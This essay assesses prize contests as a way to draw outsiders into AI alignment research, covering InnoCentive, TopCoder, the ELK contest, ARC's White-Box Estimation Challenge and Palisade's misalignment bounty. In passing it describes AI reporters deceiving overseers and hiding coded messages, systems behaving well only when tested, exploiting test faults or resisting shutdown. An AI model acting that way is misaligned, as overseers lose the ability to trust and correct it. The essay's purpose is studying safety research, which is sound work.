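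Losing entrants also do a lot of unpaid work. The 166 problems drew about 1,640 entries, of which 75 won. If each losing entry took 33 hours, they took about 52,000 hours in total. Lakhani told Xconomy (2009) that in most competitions "people over-invest" and spend more than they can win back. He thought status, learning and fun also drew people in, so they may still benefit. In the earlier InnoCentive paper, people who had free time, enjoyed hard problems or wanted the money were more likely to win.

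Paying people to enter can bring in some who would otherwise stay out. For *Increasing STEM undergraduate participation in innovative activities*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2019) ran a mobile app design contest for engineering and computer science students at the University of California, San Diego. About 100 students signed up by the deadline. They then offered $100 to a random selection of students who had not signed up, which brought the total to 190, according to UC San Diego. If everyone who accepted was paid, the offers cost about $9,000.

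The students who took part only when paid did about as well on average as the volunteers. Those with low grades did worse than volunteers with low grades, but students with high grades showed no such gap. Not volunteering was therefore a poor sign of low ability, at least among the stronger students. Several weeks of an experienced researcher's time costs much more than a student's spare weekend, so an alignment funder would have to pay far more than $100. It could limit the cost by offering the money only to people who have done good work in another field.

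### What a larger crowd adds

Suppose that the quality of entries follows a bell curve and that each entry is an independent draw from it. The expected quality of the best of *n* entries, in standard deviations above the average, is:

*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at quality *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that an entry falls below *x*. The formula averages over every possible winning quality, weighting each by the chance that one entry lands there and all the others fall below it.

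| Entries | Expected best, independent entries | Expected best, similar entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between entries, as might happen if most people try the same approach. At that correlation, the best of 100 entries is worse, on average, than the best of 10 independent ones. Going from 100 entries to 1,000 improves the winner less than going from 10 to 100, but adds ten times as much reading.

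Outsiders can help even if most of their entries are poor. If outsiders' work were one standard deviation worse on average than insiders', the best entry from a hundred outsiders would be about as good as the best from ten insiders. If the outsiders' work also varied 1.5 times as much, their best entry would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the insiders' average, compared with 1.5 for the best insider entry.

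On InnoCentive, problems that firms judged solved had attracted 17 entries on average, compared with seven for the rest. But when Lakhani and colleagues accounted for how varied the solvers' scientific interests were, the number of entries no longer had a clear effect. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a 39% higher probability of a solution. Some problems may have appealed to many fields because they were easier, so this does not prove that variety caused the success.

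The calculation also assumes that people work equally hard however many rivals they have. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) weighed this benefit of extra entrants against their discouraging effect on everyone. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, where programmers compete to write software.

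TopCoder competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer tested their programs. TopCoder divided each contest into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who could see who else was in their room and competed mainly against them. Rooms working on the same problem differed in size, largely because some people signed up but didn't appear, so the number of rivals was close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared 9,661 of these room contests, covering 645 problems, and adjusted for the competitors' skill ratings.

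Scores averaged 283, and each extra rival lowered that average by about 4.6 points. The best score in a room hardly changed, which the formula helps explain. Going from 15 entrants to 20 raises the expected best score by about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly 40 points on TopCoder's scale. But five more rivals also lower scores by 23 points on average and by about 47 near the top of the range, which roughly cancels out the gain. This is only a rough check, because the scores do not follow a bell curve.

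The result depended on the type of problem. Some problems belonged to a single area of programming and had a standard solution. In one, competitors had to work out how many playing cards were needed to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82% of the programs submitted were correct. Other problems combined several areas. In one, competitors had to calculate the chance of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

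| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in a single area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors worsened the best score when the right method was well known. When it was not, more competitors seem to have improved the best score by 2.2 points, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. There is stronger evidence that the effect differs between the two types of problem. Boudreau and colleagues recommended opening a contest to everyone only when it is very uncertain which approach will work. This is the case for much of alignment research.

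TopCoder contests are very different from alignment research. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so we can learn little from the results about going from 20 entrants to 500. A contest lasting months also gives people more chance to give up, or never start, if they think the field is crowded. But *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a later correction to Terwiesch and Xu's theory, shows that some of the most expert solvers may work harder when more people enter, because they expect to need a better entry to win. Organisers could keep the number of entrants private until the contest ends, as Boudreau and colleagues suggested.

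A larger crowd helps only if the judges can recognise the best entry. TopCoder could judge a program by running it, and InnoCentive's clients could often test a sample in the laboratory. If judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the entry they picked from 100 would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, slightly worse than the true best of ten.

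## Alignment idea contests judged by hand

Written ideas about alignment can't be tested by running them, as TopCoder could do with programs, so a contest that pays for them depends on what its judges already believe and how many hours they can spend reading. Three such contests between 2017 and 2023 drew more than 400 entries in total.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who funded it. They offered a total of $5,000 for publicly posted technical, philosophical or strategic ideas. A blog post was enough, and early entrants could get feedback and improve their work. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the first round a success. It had drawn more than 40 entries, so they tripled the prize money and opened a second round.

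That round drew 37 entries, according to a second *Announcement* by Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018). By the summer, they reported only 12 participants. They thought the deadline might have been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for more than five months, but it drew only 10 entries.

| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | 40+ | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
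| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

In the last *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form.

### Why entries fell

Most of the explanations came in the discussion under that final post. One of the organisers thought the prize had offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. But the prize had been just as small and obscure in the first round, when 40 people entered. The organiser answered that a contest with fewer entries carries less prestige and so attracts fewer still.

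Fading novelty, which the organisers also suggested, fits the timing better. The first round may also have used up a backlog of unfinished ideas. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who won that round, had left his post in a drafts folder for months, one-fifth written, and said he would probably not have finished it without the prize. If other people had similar drafts, the first round collected several years of ideas and the fourth only a few months' worth, so entries would have fallen even if nobody had lost interest.

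Some people lost heart, however. One entrant felt in the second round that the winners' work was more polished than anything a beginner could write. This person guessed that about 30 people had tried alignment because of the prize and then given up because they felt the same way. Another commenter suspected that entrants disliked competing with professional researchers who already had funding. A third had stopped thinking about the prize because it seemed to reward work that would have happened anyway.

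Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI and a student named Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 paid.

A commenter who wanted the prize to continue argued that entries would level off on their own, since fewer rivals meant better odds. Entries did nearly level off, at 12 and then 10, but the last round was open more than twice as long. The average payment per entry had also risen fivefold since the first round without bringing people back, perhaps because those who left believed they could not win.

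The organisers' limited time explains why the prize closed, but not why entries fell. LessWrong's page on the prize lists two bottlenecks, prestige and the organisers' time. The organiser who proposed closing the prize said it was no fun to run a project that wasn't growing, and had no good ideas for changing that. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Several readers reminded him, and one later looked for the write-up but couldn't find it.

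The closure disappointed some people who had hoped to enter later. One had not finished an entry in time for the last round, and a doctoral student had planned to enter once there was more research to write up. Another commenter argued that organisers should commit to running a prize for some time, because people would be more willing to spend six months on an idea if they could rely on a reward at the end. Applicants to the Alignment Project lost that certainty when its promised second round did not open.

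### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

The first prize in round two went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper that they had already been writing. A commenter did not see the point of the award if the prize was supposed to produce new work. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that good alignment researchers should have plenty of money. The same person added that if judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every entrant would have to pretend that it had caused theirs.

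Both arguments are reasonable for a prize that rewards research. They are weaker for one that looks for overlooked people, since an established professor's research paper will usually beat a newcomer's first attempt. One commenter proposed splitting the prize into a prestigious award for the best work and a fund that would pay for any work above a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. Professionals would gain little from the fund, but it would depend on entrants reporting their income honestly.

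The prize changed what some insiders wrote. Garrabrant said that finishing his winning post had led to his later posts, which won him a prize in round two. Kosoy, who dislikes publishing anything without a substantial theorem, thought she would probably not have written her winning research agenda if not for the prize, or would have written it much later. The prize also encouraged at least one amateur, who had ignored the original announcement and changed their mind only on seeing who had won. This person wrote after the first round that the prize seemed to show that serious researchers wanted to hear from ordinary LessWrong readers. Another person had not realised that blog posts counted.

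By the end, one organiser concluded that a competition was the wrong way to bring in beginners, who need small, gradual rewards. Others suggested paying mentors when their students won, but several people replied that most researchers able to mentor were already doing as much as they could.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, opened a much larger contest on a single problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of events, even if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so it must in some sense represent the fact that the diamond has gone. The owners train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault,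 rewarding it for correct answers in simple cases that they can check. Two different reporters would do equally well in those cases. One reports what the AI knows, while the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Only the first would reveal the theft when a picture covers the lens, but the owners cannot tell which one they have trained.

Entrants proposed training methods that would produce the honest reporter. The judges then tried to describe a situation in which the method would still produce the dishonest one. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for a method that survived every counterexample published so far, even if the judges had already thought of the method and could break it with a new counterexample. A promising idea that was new to them could win $50,000.

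One popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that the truth is more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. The judges answered that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, which could help the second AI even if the answers were false. Proposals with this flaw received at most an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the code by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. To find a case where this failed, the judges had to imagine a reporter that hid its message in details nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They counted this as a new assumption, so those entrants won prizes.

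This contest suited beginners better than the AI Alignment Prize did, because entrants had to meet a fixed standard rather than beat professionals. The centre invited "dumb" questions and offered to say whether a rough outline was likely to qualify. Holden Karnofsky, then on its board, explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly meant to find researchers the centre could hire, and that the centre feared good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed.

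Even so, Karnofsky expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, which came with a long and dense technical report. He spent 20 to 30 hours himself. An engineer with two free evenings a week might need a month to put in that much time, and the contest lasted only slightly longer.

### 197 proposals, many of them alike

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them and honourable mentions of $1,000 each to another 24, for a total of $274,000. The remaining proposals, about 72%, received no award.

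The judges were surprised by how many good proposals they received, and some contained tricks or counterexamples they had not seen before. But most took approaches the centre had already considered, and the judges said they had underestimated how much the entries would converge. They could sort about 90% of the proposals into nine main strategies and a few smaller groups. When entries are this similar, more entries may add few ideas.

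Entries that repeat known ideas are less disappointing when a contest is meant to find people. Xu wrote that the centre had spent about nine months on the problem. Someone who reaches the same ideas in a few weeks has shown ability, even after allowing for the worked examples in the centre's report. The centre deliberately did not reward only novelty, which would have meant overlooking such people.

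Reading 197 proposals by hand also produced mistakes. The judges said they had made many uncertain decisions, had used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct their errors. One entrant with an honourable mention argued that the judges had put a proposal in the wrong category and rejected it with a counterexample that didn't apply. After a long exchange, one judge realised that he had been looking at a different submission by the same person. He then agreed that the idea was more promising than some of the others, though he still expected it to fail. Few people, especially newcomers, would argue with a judge for that long.

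Early proposals also won more money on average. The centre evaluated 30 proposals that arrived by 14 January and awarded them a total of $70,000, an average of about $2,300. The other 167 averaged no more than about $1,200. Early entrants may have been better, but later ones also had to address any counterexamples the judges had since added. People who already followed the centre's work had the best chance of entering early.

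### A contest for newcomers

AI Alignment Awards, a project funded by Open Philanthropy, announced two contests in late 2022 with prizes of up to $100,000. The first was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A robot that has only found coins beside a door may learn to go to the door and ignore the coins. The second was about ensuring that a powerful AI would let people shut it down. AI Alignment Awards described people who had never done alignment research as its "main target audience" and asked for proposals of only 500 words.

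Several researchers objected to the format. One pointed out that the four judges together had only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, and predicted that most people in his lab would conclude that alignment was a cause for rich people who knew nothing about machine learning. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run another contest, thought large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". A third critic, who had worked on corrigibility, called this one an essay contest and disliked the plan for students to screen entries. He also worried that two judges believed alignment required a scientific revolution and might dismiss more modest proposals.

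The organisers replied that they had not designed the contest for established researchers. They had picked judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and believed that nobody yet understood them well enough to write precise criteria. This is a fair defence of the panel's expertise, but it doesn't address the worry that the judges shared opinions. A panel drawn from the handful of people who have studied a problem will tend to recognise good work when it resembles their own.

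AI Alignment Awards closed its contest in May 2023, after extending the deadline. It received 118 entries and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, worth $61,000 in total. The largest was far below the advertised $100,000, and the earlier ELK contest had also not awarded its top prize of $50,000.

The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. He proved two theorems about why useful agents tend either to resist shutdown or to seek it, and proposed training an AI to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later. The AI would still have no preference if one of the options became slightly better, so it would have no reason to give up even a little to change the timing.

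The 500-word limit made it easy to enter, but a newcomer who prepared only 500 words would have been at a disadvantage. Three of the winners attached longer documents with mathematics, diagrams or a full research paper, and a fourth entry summarised a study that had already produced 154 datasets for testing language models.

The judges' comments suggest that they looked for promise as well as results. John Wentworth did not think Thane Ruthenis's proposal would work, but he praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem, and Ruthenis won $11,000. Wentworth also restated Paul de Font-Reaulx's main idea in what he called standard technical language before judging it new and interesting. If no judge had been willing to translate it, that entry might have lost because of its vocabulary.

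### What became of the winners

The table below gives a rough count of how many winners were already in or near the field, based on the organisers' announcements and what winners wrote about themselves. A winner counts as in or near the field if these records show a post at an organisation working on alignment, or earlier alignment work or training. For the ELK contest, the count covers only the winners named in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

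| | Winners | In or near the field | Mainly in another field | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, all rounds | 14 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| ELK contest, first round | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AI Alignment Awards, main prizes | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Many of the unclear cases could also be insiders. The final announcement of the AI Alignment Prize gave no affiliations, for example, and "unaffiliated" in the earlier ones did not always mean unknown. Alex Mennen, an unaffiliated winner in the first round, had developed part of his entry at a summer programme for AI researchers.

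The insiders among the later winners were often very close to the organisers. Ethan Perez, who led one of the winning teams in the AI Alignment Awards, advised the project, so the organisers paid only his three teammates. Karnofsky's ELK proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the centre's board. Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 in the ELK contest, had already influenced an idea that won someone else an earlier retroactive prize. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the recipient of that prize said he had asked the centre to give Viteri a quarter of it because one of Viteri's forum comments had helped him so much.

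Turner is the one clear case of a winner whose main work was in another field. When he won his first prize in 2018, he was researching the computational design of molecules and worked on alignment for five to ten hours a week, often on walks or during dull classes. He corrected a LessWrong staff member who had assumed that every winner was free to work on alignment full time. Six months later he won a prize at the top level, as did Garrabrant and his co-author Abram Demski. But Turner had developed his first winning idea for an application to an AI safety research centre, so he was already trying to enter the field before he won a prize.

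At least two of the ELK winners have made careers in alignment. Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round. That summer he joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and he later did postdoctoral research on how AI models work internally. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty in AI models and on ways to audit and oversee them. This work is close to the subject of the contest.

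Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. He went on to work for the Alignment Research Center, served as its executive director, and stayed as head of research when Christiano returned to run it. The contest was meant to lead to hires like this, but the centre could probably have found Hilton by asking around. He is a mathematician who came to the centre from OpenAI, where he worked on training models with human feedback (MATS, *Jacob Hilton*).

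Both men might have followed the same path without a prize. People who spend their evenings on an unsolved alignment problem are already more interested in the field than most, and judges pick the most capable of them. The money and recognition may have helped Marks get into MATS, or MATS may have accepted him for the same abilities that impressed the judges.

Counting winners can also miss people the contest helped in other ways. In early 2022, junior researchers in Berkeley held weekend retreats on ELK and discussed their proposals over meals. One participant invited a friend from a university effective altruism group to come and work on the problem with him. She stayed to study AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic. He thought the contest had brought her into the field much sooner, but she heard about it from him, when he was already taking part.

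The centre could still learn more by comparing what happened to the prizewinners with what happened to the people who received honourable mentions, having narrowly missed a full prize. If many more of the prizewinners now work in alignment, the prize may have made a difference. But with 24 proposals in one group and 32 in the other, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points either way, so only a very large effect would show up. When the centre held another contest in 2026, it chose a task whose entries a computer could score.

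## Alignment contests whose entries can be checked

Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, submit a program, and a computer measures how accurate its answers are. The centre's partner is AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) promised at least $100,000 for the later rounds. The prize total had passed $150,000 by the time the first paid round opened in June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

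### Estimating a network's average output

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit in the contest's networks multiplies its inputs by randomly chosen weights and adds the results, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Entrants' programs receive the weights and must estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

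The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. A single unit with one input is enough to show its weakness. If the input *Z* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, calculus gives the exact answer:

*E*[max(*Z*, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ *z* φ(*z*) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Someone who didn't know the exact answer could estimate it by drawing 10,000 random inputs, replacing the negative ones with zero and taking the average. The unit's output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the typical error would be 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Making the error ten times smaller would take a million samples. A computer can compare the two answers to determine which method is better, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a student submitted the method.

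Adding a second layer makes the calculation harder. Suppose a third unit receives the difference between the outputs of two such units with independent inputs. That difference does not follow a bell curve. A shortcut is to treat it as a bell curve with the correct average and spread, but this puts the third unit's average output at 0.329, when the true value is 0.282. About 120 random samples would give an equally accurate estimate. The shortcut works better in a wide network, where each unit adds up hundreds of inputs and the total is closer to a bell curve. In a deep network, the remaining errors build up from layer to layer.

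Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, improved on the shortcut by also tracking how the numbers in each layer depart from a bell curve. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, their method was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing, measured by squared error. They conjectured a limit on that error, relative to the natural variation in the output:

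*squared error* ≤ *c* × (*L*/*n*)ᴷ

*L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width, and *K* is the level of detail the method tracks. The method tracks only averages at *K* = 1, adds spreads and correlations at *K* = 2, and adds lopsidedness at *K* = 3. The constant *c* depends only on *K*. At *K* = 3, doubling the depth raises the limit eightfold.

### Why the centre cares about random networks

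The centre would eventually like to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. If a system did so on one input in a million, 10,000 test runs would have a 99% chance of missing it. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well. Studying the weights directly could avoid both problems. Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over sampling grew as the estimated event became rarer.

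But a random network has no goals and nothing to hide. Hilton and colleagues hope that researchers can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. They acknowledge that even tiny trained models are difficult to analyse this way. Someone who does well in the contest has shown a talent for a kind of mathematics the centre needs, but whether their work makes AI safer depends on whether the methods can be adapted to trained networks.

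### The rules and rounds

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | mid-June | 31 July | 17 October |
| Width × hidden layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Depth ÷ width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

An entry's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and the lowest score wins. A minimum share stops inaccurate programs that use very little computing from doing well. The Phase 1 budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. The official answers come from running each network a billion times, according to the *ground truth* page of AIcrowd's documentation. With plain sampling, halving the number of samples halves the computing but doubles the squared error, so the score stays the same and only a better method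 could improve it.

AIcrowd shows scores on a public leaderboard during each phase, but awards the prizes after rerunning the chosen entries on new networks. It was still rerunning Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened, so the Phase 1 leaderboard is provisional.

### Who entered

Phase 1 had 311 entrants, more than any of the hand-judged alignment contests. One of them, a security engineer who writes as jamesrahenry, came 133rd and wrote *predicting a network without running*. He counted twenty participants who had published their methods. Most of the others appear only as usernames, so we can't tell how many were new to alignment. AIcrowd could ask entrants about their field and earlier alignment work when they register, and keep the answers out of the scoring.

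Entrants needed no references or publications, and they got feedback quickly. Each team could submit up to 50 entries a day in Phase 1 and 10 in Phase 2. No research sponsor or grantmaker could comment on a stranger's ideas that often. Entrants also helped one another. For example, keenanpepper published a set of 500,000 random networks with their average outputs, which jamesrahenry and at least two others used.

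However, the prizes for high scores gave entrants a reason to keep their best methods secret. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored higher than their own, almost none of which were documented. Prizewinners have to release their code, but a funder would learn little about the people who placed just below them.

Entrants did not need a reputation to win a prize, but those living in places under comprehensive sanctions could compete only without prize money. Winners had 14 days to return their paperwork, and an entrant in Ukraine warned in the discussion under AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that some of the documents would probably take longer to obtain. The entrant had emailed twice in September without an answer. AIcrowd apologised and said it would pay by international bank transfer and settle the tax documents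 case by case.

### High scores without the ideas the centre wanted

Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling. In the warm-up round, the leading entries did build on the centre's own method. But on the much deeper networks of Phase 1, the best entries tended to refine sampling. Several teams replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible.

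One team, trim_qewas, showed that the centre's approach had little chance in that round. They took a simple version of it and replaced its estimates with the true values, which no real entry could know. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that even this version would have come only about fifth. The test gives an upper limit for a whole family of methods, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it could save other researchers months of work. The team's own entry finished in the middle of the table, so a funder that recruited from the top of the leaderboard would have missed them.

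For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like the centre's. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, this lowered the limit on the error at *K* = 3 by a factor of 512. The change seems to have had some effect. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person team that ranked about tenth in Phase 2 with a version of the centre's method, and published all of it before the deadline.

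A funder that runs a scored contest gets whatever the scoring rule rewards, and may have to change the problem to get the ideas it hoped for. In Phase 1, Team Puffi made the kind of progress the centre wants, cutting the error of the centre's *K* = 3 method by 77% on the same test networks. But the new method's error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design, and its score was about 18 times worse than that of another of the team's entries.

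The centre had anticipated this problem and set aside a prize for the best idea. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that staff will use written explanations to choose the method that most improves their understanding. But staff planned to start with the highest scorers and, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), expected to review roughly the top ten, possibly more. An excellent idea with a poor score could still go unread. The centre could reduce this risk by asking entrants to nominate one another's write-ups, since many had already read each other's work closely.

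### Gaming the score

For much of Phase 1, the two leading scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. Several entrants investigated and concluded that the scores could not be genuine. AIcrowd removed both entries when it recalculated the leaderboard. Another entrant, mliston, found a bug in the program that counts computation. The bug roughly doubled the budget, and mliston used it to reach about eleventh place, then reported it and declared the score invalid.

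Entrants could also tune their programs to the 50 networks used for the public leaderboard. In a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, one entrant pointed out a submission that used varying amounts of computing on the public networks but the same amount on every hidden one. AIcrowd replied that only the results on new networks would decide the prizes. Tuning is therefore more likely to mislead a recruiter who looks at the public ranking than to affect who wins the prizes.

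Phase 2 banned any calculation outside the official counting program. Automated checks examined every entry, and staff reviewed those the checks could not settle. Judging by computer therefore takes more work than it seems. Once the system works, scoring another entry takes very little effort, but somebody has to build it, answer questions about the rules and fix the faults that entrants find. In a contest with 40 entries, reading them by hand might well take less time.

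These episodes also showed abilities that the scores did not measure. People who investigate a suspicious result, or report a bug that benefits them, would be useful in alignment research, where AI systems sometimes exploit faults in their tests. AIcrowd offered separate awards, typically of $500 to $5,000, for contributions to the community. A funder looking for careful researchers may find the list of recipients as useful as the leaderboard.

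### When an AI does most of the work

Hilton and colleagues encouraged entrants to use AI models as much as they liked, partly to see how far this would get them. Entrants had to disclose their AI use, and nearly all the later write-ups described experiments run largely by AI agents. Andrei Bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report on his entry, said he had not touched a line of code in his editor during the contest. In a comment under *A technique census of Phase 1*, another entrant wrote that their AI tools "did the bulk of the work" and that they had been "kind of worthless" themselves. This entrant had also run out of paid AI use several times, so a good score may depend partly on what a person can afford.

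Bulzan also wondered whether so many teams had similar designs because they used similar AI models. If so, extra entrants would add fewer new ideas.

So a score is becoming weaker evidence of a person's ability. Anthropic tested this more directly by having AI agents develop ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, each measured by a benchmark. It gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The researchers might have done better with several weeks, but an AI can most easily make progress by trial and error in contests with a clear score.

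A funder could allow for this by running an AI agent alone on the problem with a fixed budget and publishing its score. Bulzan proposed something similar, a standing test of the best score an AI can reach in four hours. Entrants who beat the agent's score would have contributed something, even if only better instructions for an AI. The funder could then talk to them, asking them to explain their method and predict what would happen if the network changed. Half-hour conversations with the top 30 would take 15 hours.

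### Palisade's bounty for misbehaving AI

A contest can also have computers check that an entry works and people judge its quality. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran such a contest from 5 August to 9 September 2025, asking for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users did not intend. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the contest worked.

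Entrants sent a prompt, a description and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, and a language model searched the records for genuine misalignment. Staff then examined all the examples and chose the winners. They had published eight criteria:

- the example would interest the public enough to spread
- it was within the abilities of current or near-future AI
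- a non-expert could easily see the threat
- it involved real harm or an ethical violation
- the misbehaviour arose without a contrived prompt
- it was new
- two or three sentences could explain it
- it did not depend on impossible events

Running the agent shows whether an example works, but not whether it is new or likely to spread. So entrants could learn from the criteria what Palisade wanted, but the decision still depended partly on the judges' taste.

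Palisade received 295 submissions and made nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The top award went to an entry called "Tower of Hanoi". The list of awards gives the titles of the winning entries but not the entrants' names. That suits a contest meant to collect examples, but it does little for a winner who needs a reputation. The awards totalled $3,750, or about $13 per submission, compared with about $1,400 per proposal in the centre's 2022 contest.

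### How much of alignment a computer can score

To score entries automatically, a funder needs correct answers, or at least a reliable way to recognise them. The White-Box Estimation Challenge has correct answers because its networks are small enough to run a billion times. Nobody could produce such an answer key for a powerful AI that misbehaves only in rare situations it has not yet encountered. A computer can check a proof about shutdown, such as Elliott Thornley's, if someone writes it in a formal language, but a person must judge whether the theorem describes the AI systems people will build. The choice of which problem to study is even harder to score. Contests like this one will therefore find people who are good at solving stated problems, but will tend to miss people who are good at finding the right problem.

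A good score does not make someone an alignment researcher. An entrant can solve the problem, collect the prize and go back to other work, as most of InnoCentive's winners did.

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* (Stanford AIMS), which ran from September to November 2026, offered a better route into research. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether a given AI system had answered a question correctly. If a program gave a probability *p* of a correct answer, its penalty was (1 − *p*)² when the system was right and *p*² when it was wrong, so always guessing 50% gave a penalty of 0.25. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, chose it as one of 16 official competitions. The organisers offered no cash, but every team that submitted an entry would share authorship of a paper about the results, and the top teams would present their methods at the conference. For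 someone without a research record, a publication and a few days among researchers could be worth more than $5,000, because the next funder will ask what they have published.

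## How reviewers treat unfamiliar people and ideas

Reviewers may score an outsider's entry to an open call lower because they don't know the applicant's name or find the idea or wording strange. Rejections alone can't show whether this happens, because a rejected proposal may simply have been weak. Two medical funders offer better evidence, because they hid applicants' names and let researchers analyse every reviewer's scores.

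### New ideas at Harvard Medical School

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at Harvard Medical School into an experiment. The university's president emailed an open call for research ideas about endocrine diseases, which affect hormones. Applicants worked alone and usually wrote about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance of sharing in $1 million of research grants at a second stage.

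The call drew 150 proposals. The organisers recruited 142 reviewers from the university, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and gave each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Because the organisers assigned proposals at random and hid the names of applicants and reviewers from each other, specialists were no more likely than other reviewers to receive weak proposals, and had little chance to favour their friends.

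The team measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the standard keywords that medical librarians use to index research. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of these keywords that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 pairs.

Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Those whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about 0.9 points higher than those whose work was closest (margin of error 0.2 to 1.5). Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. Reviewers also scored the most novel proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel. A little novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

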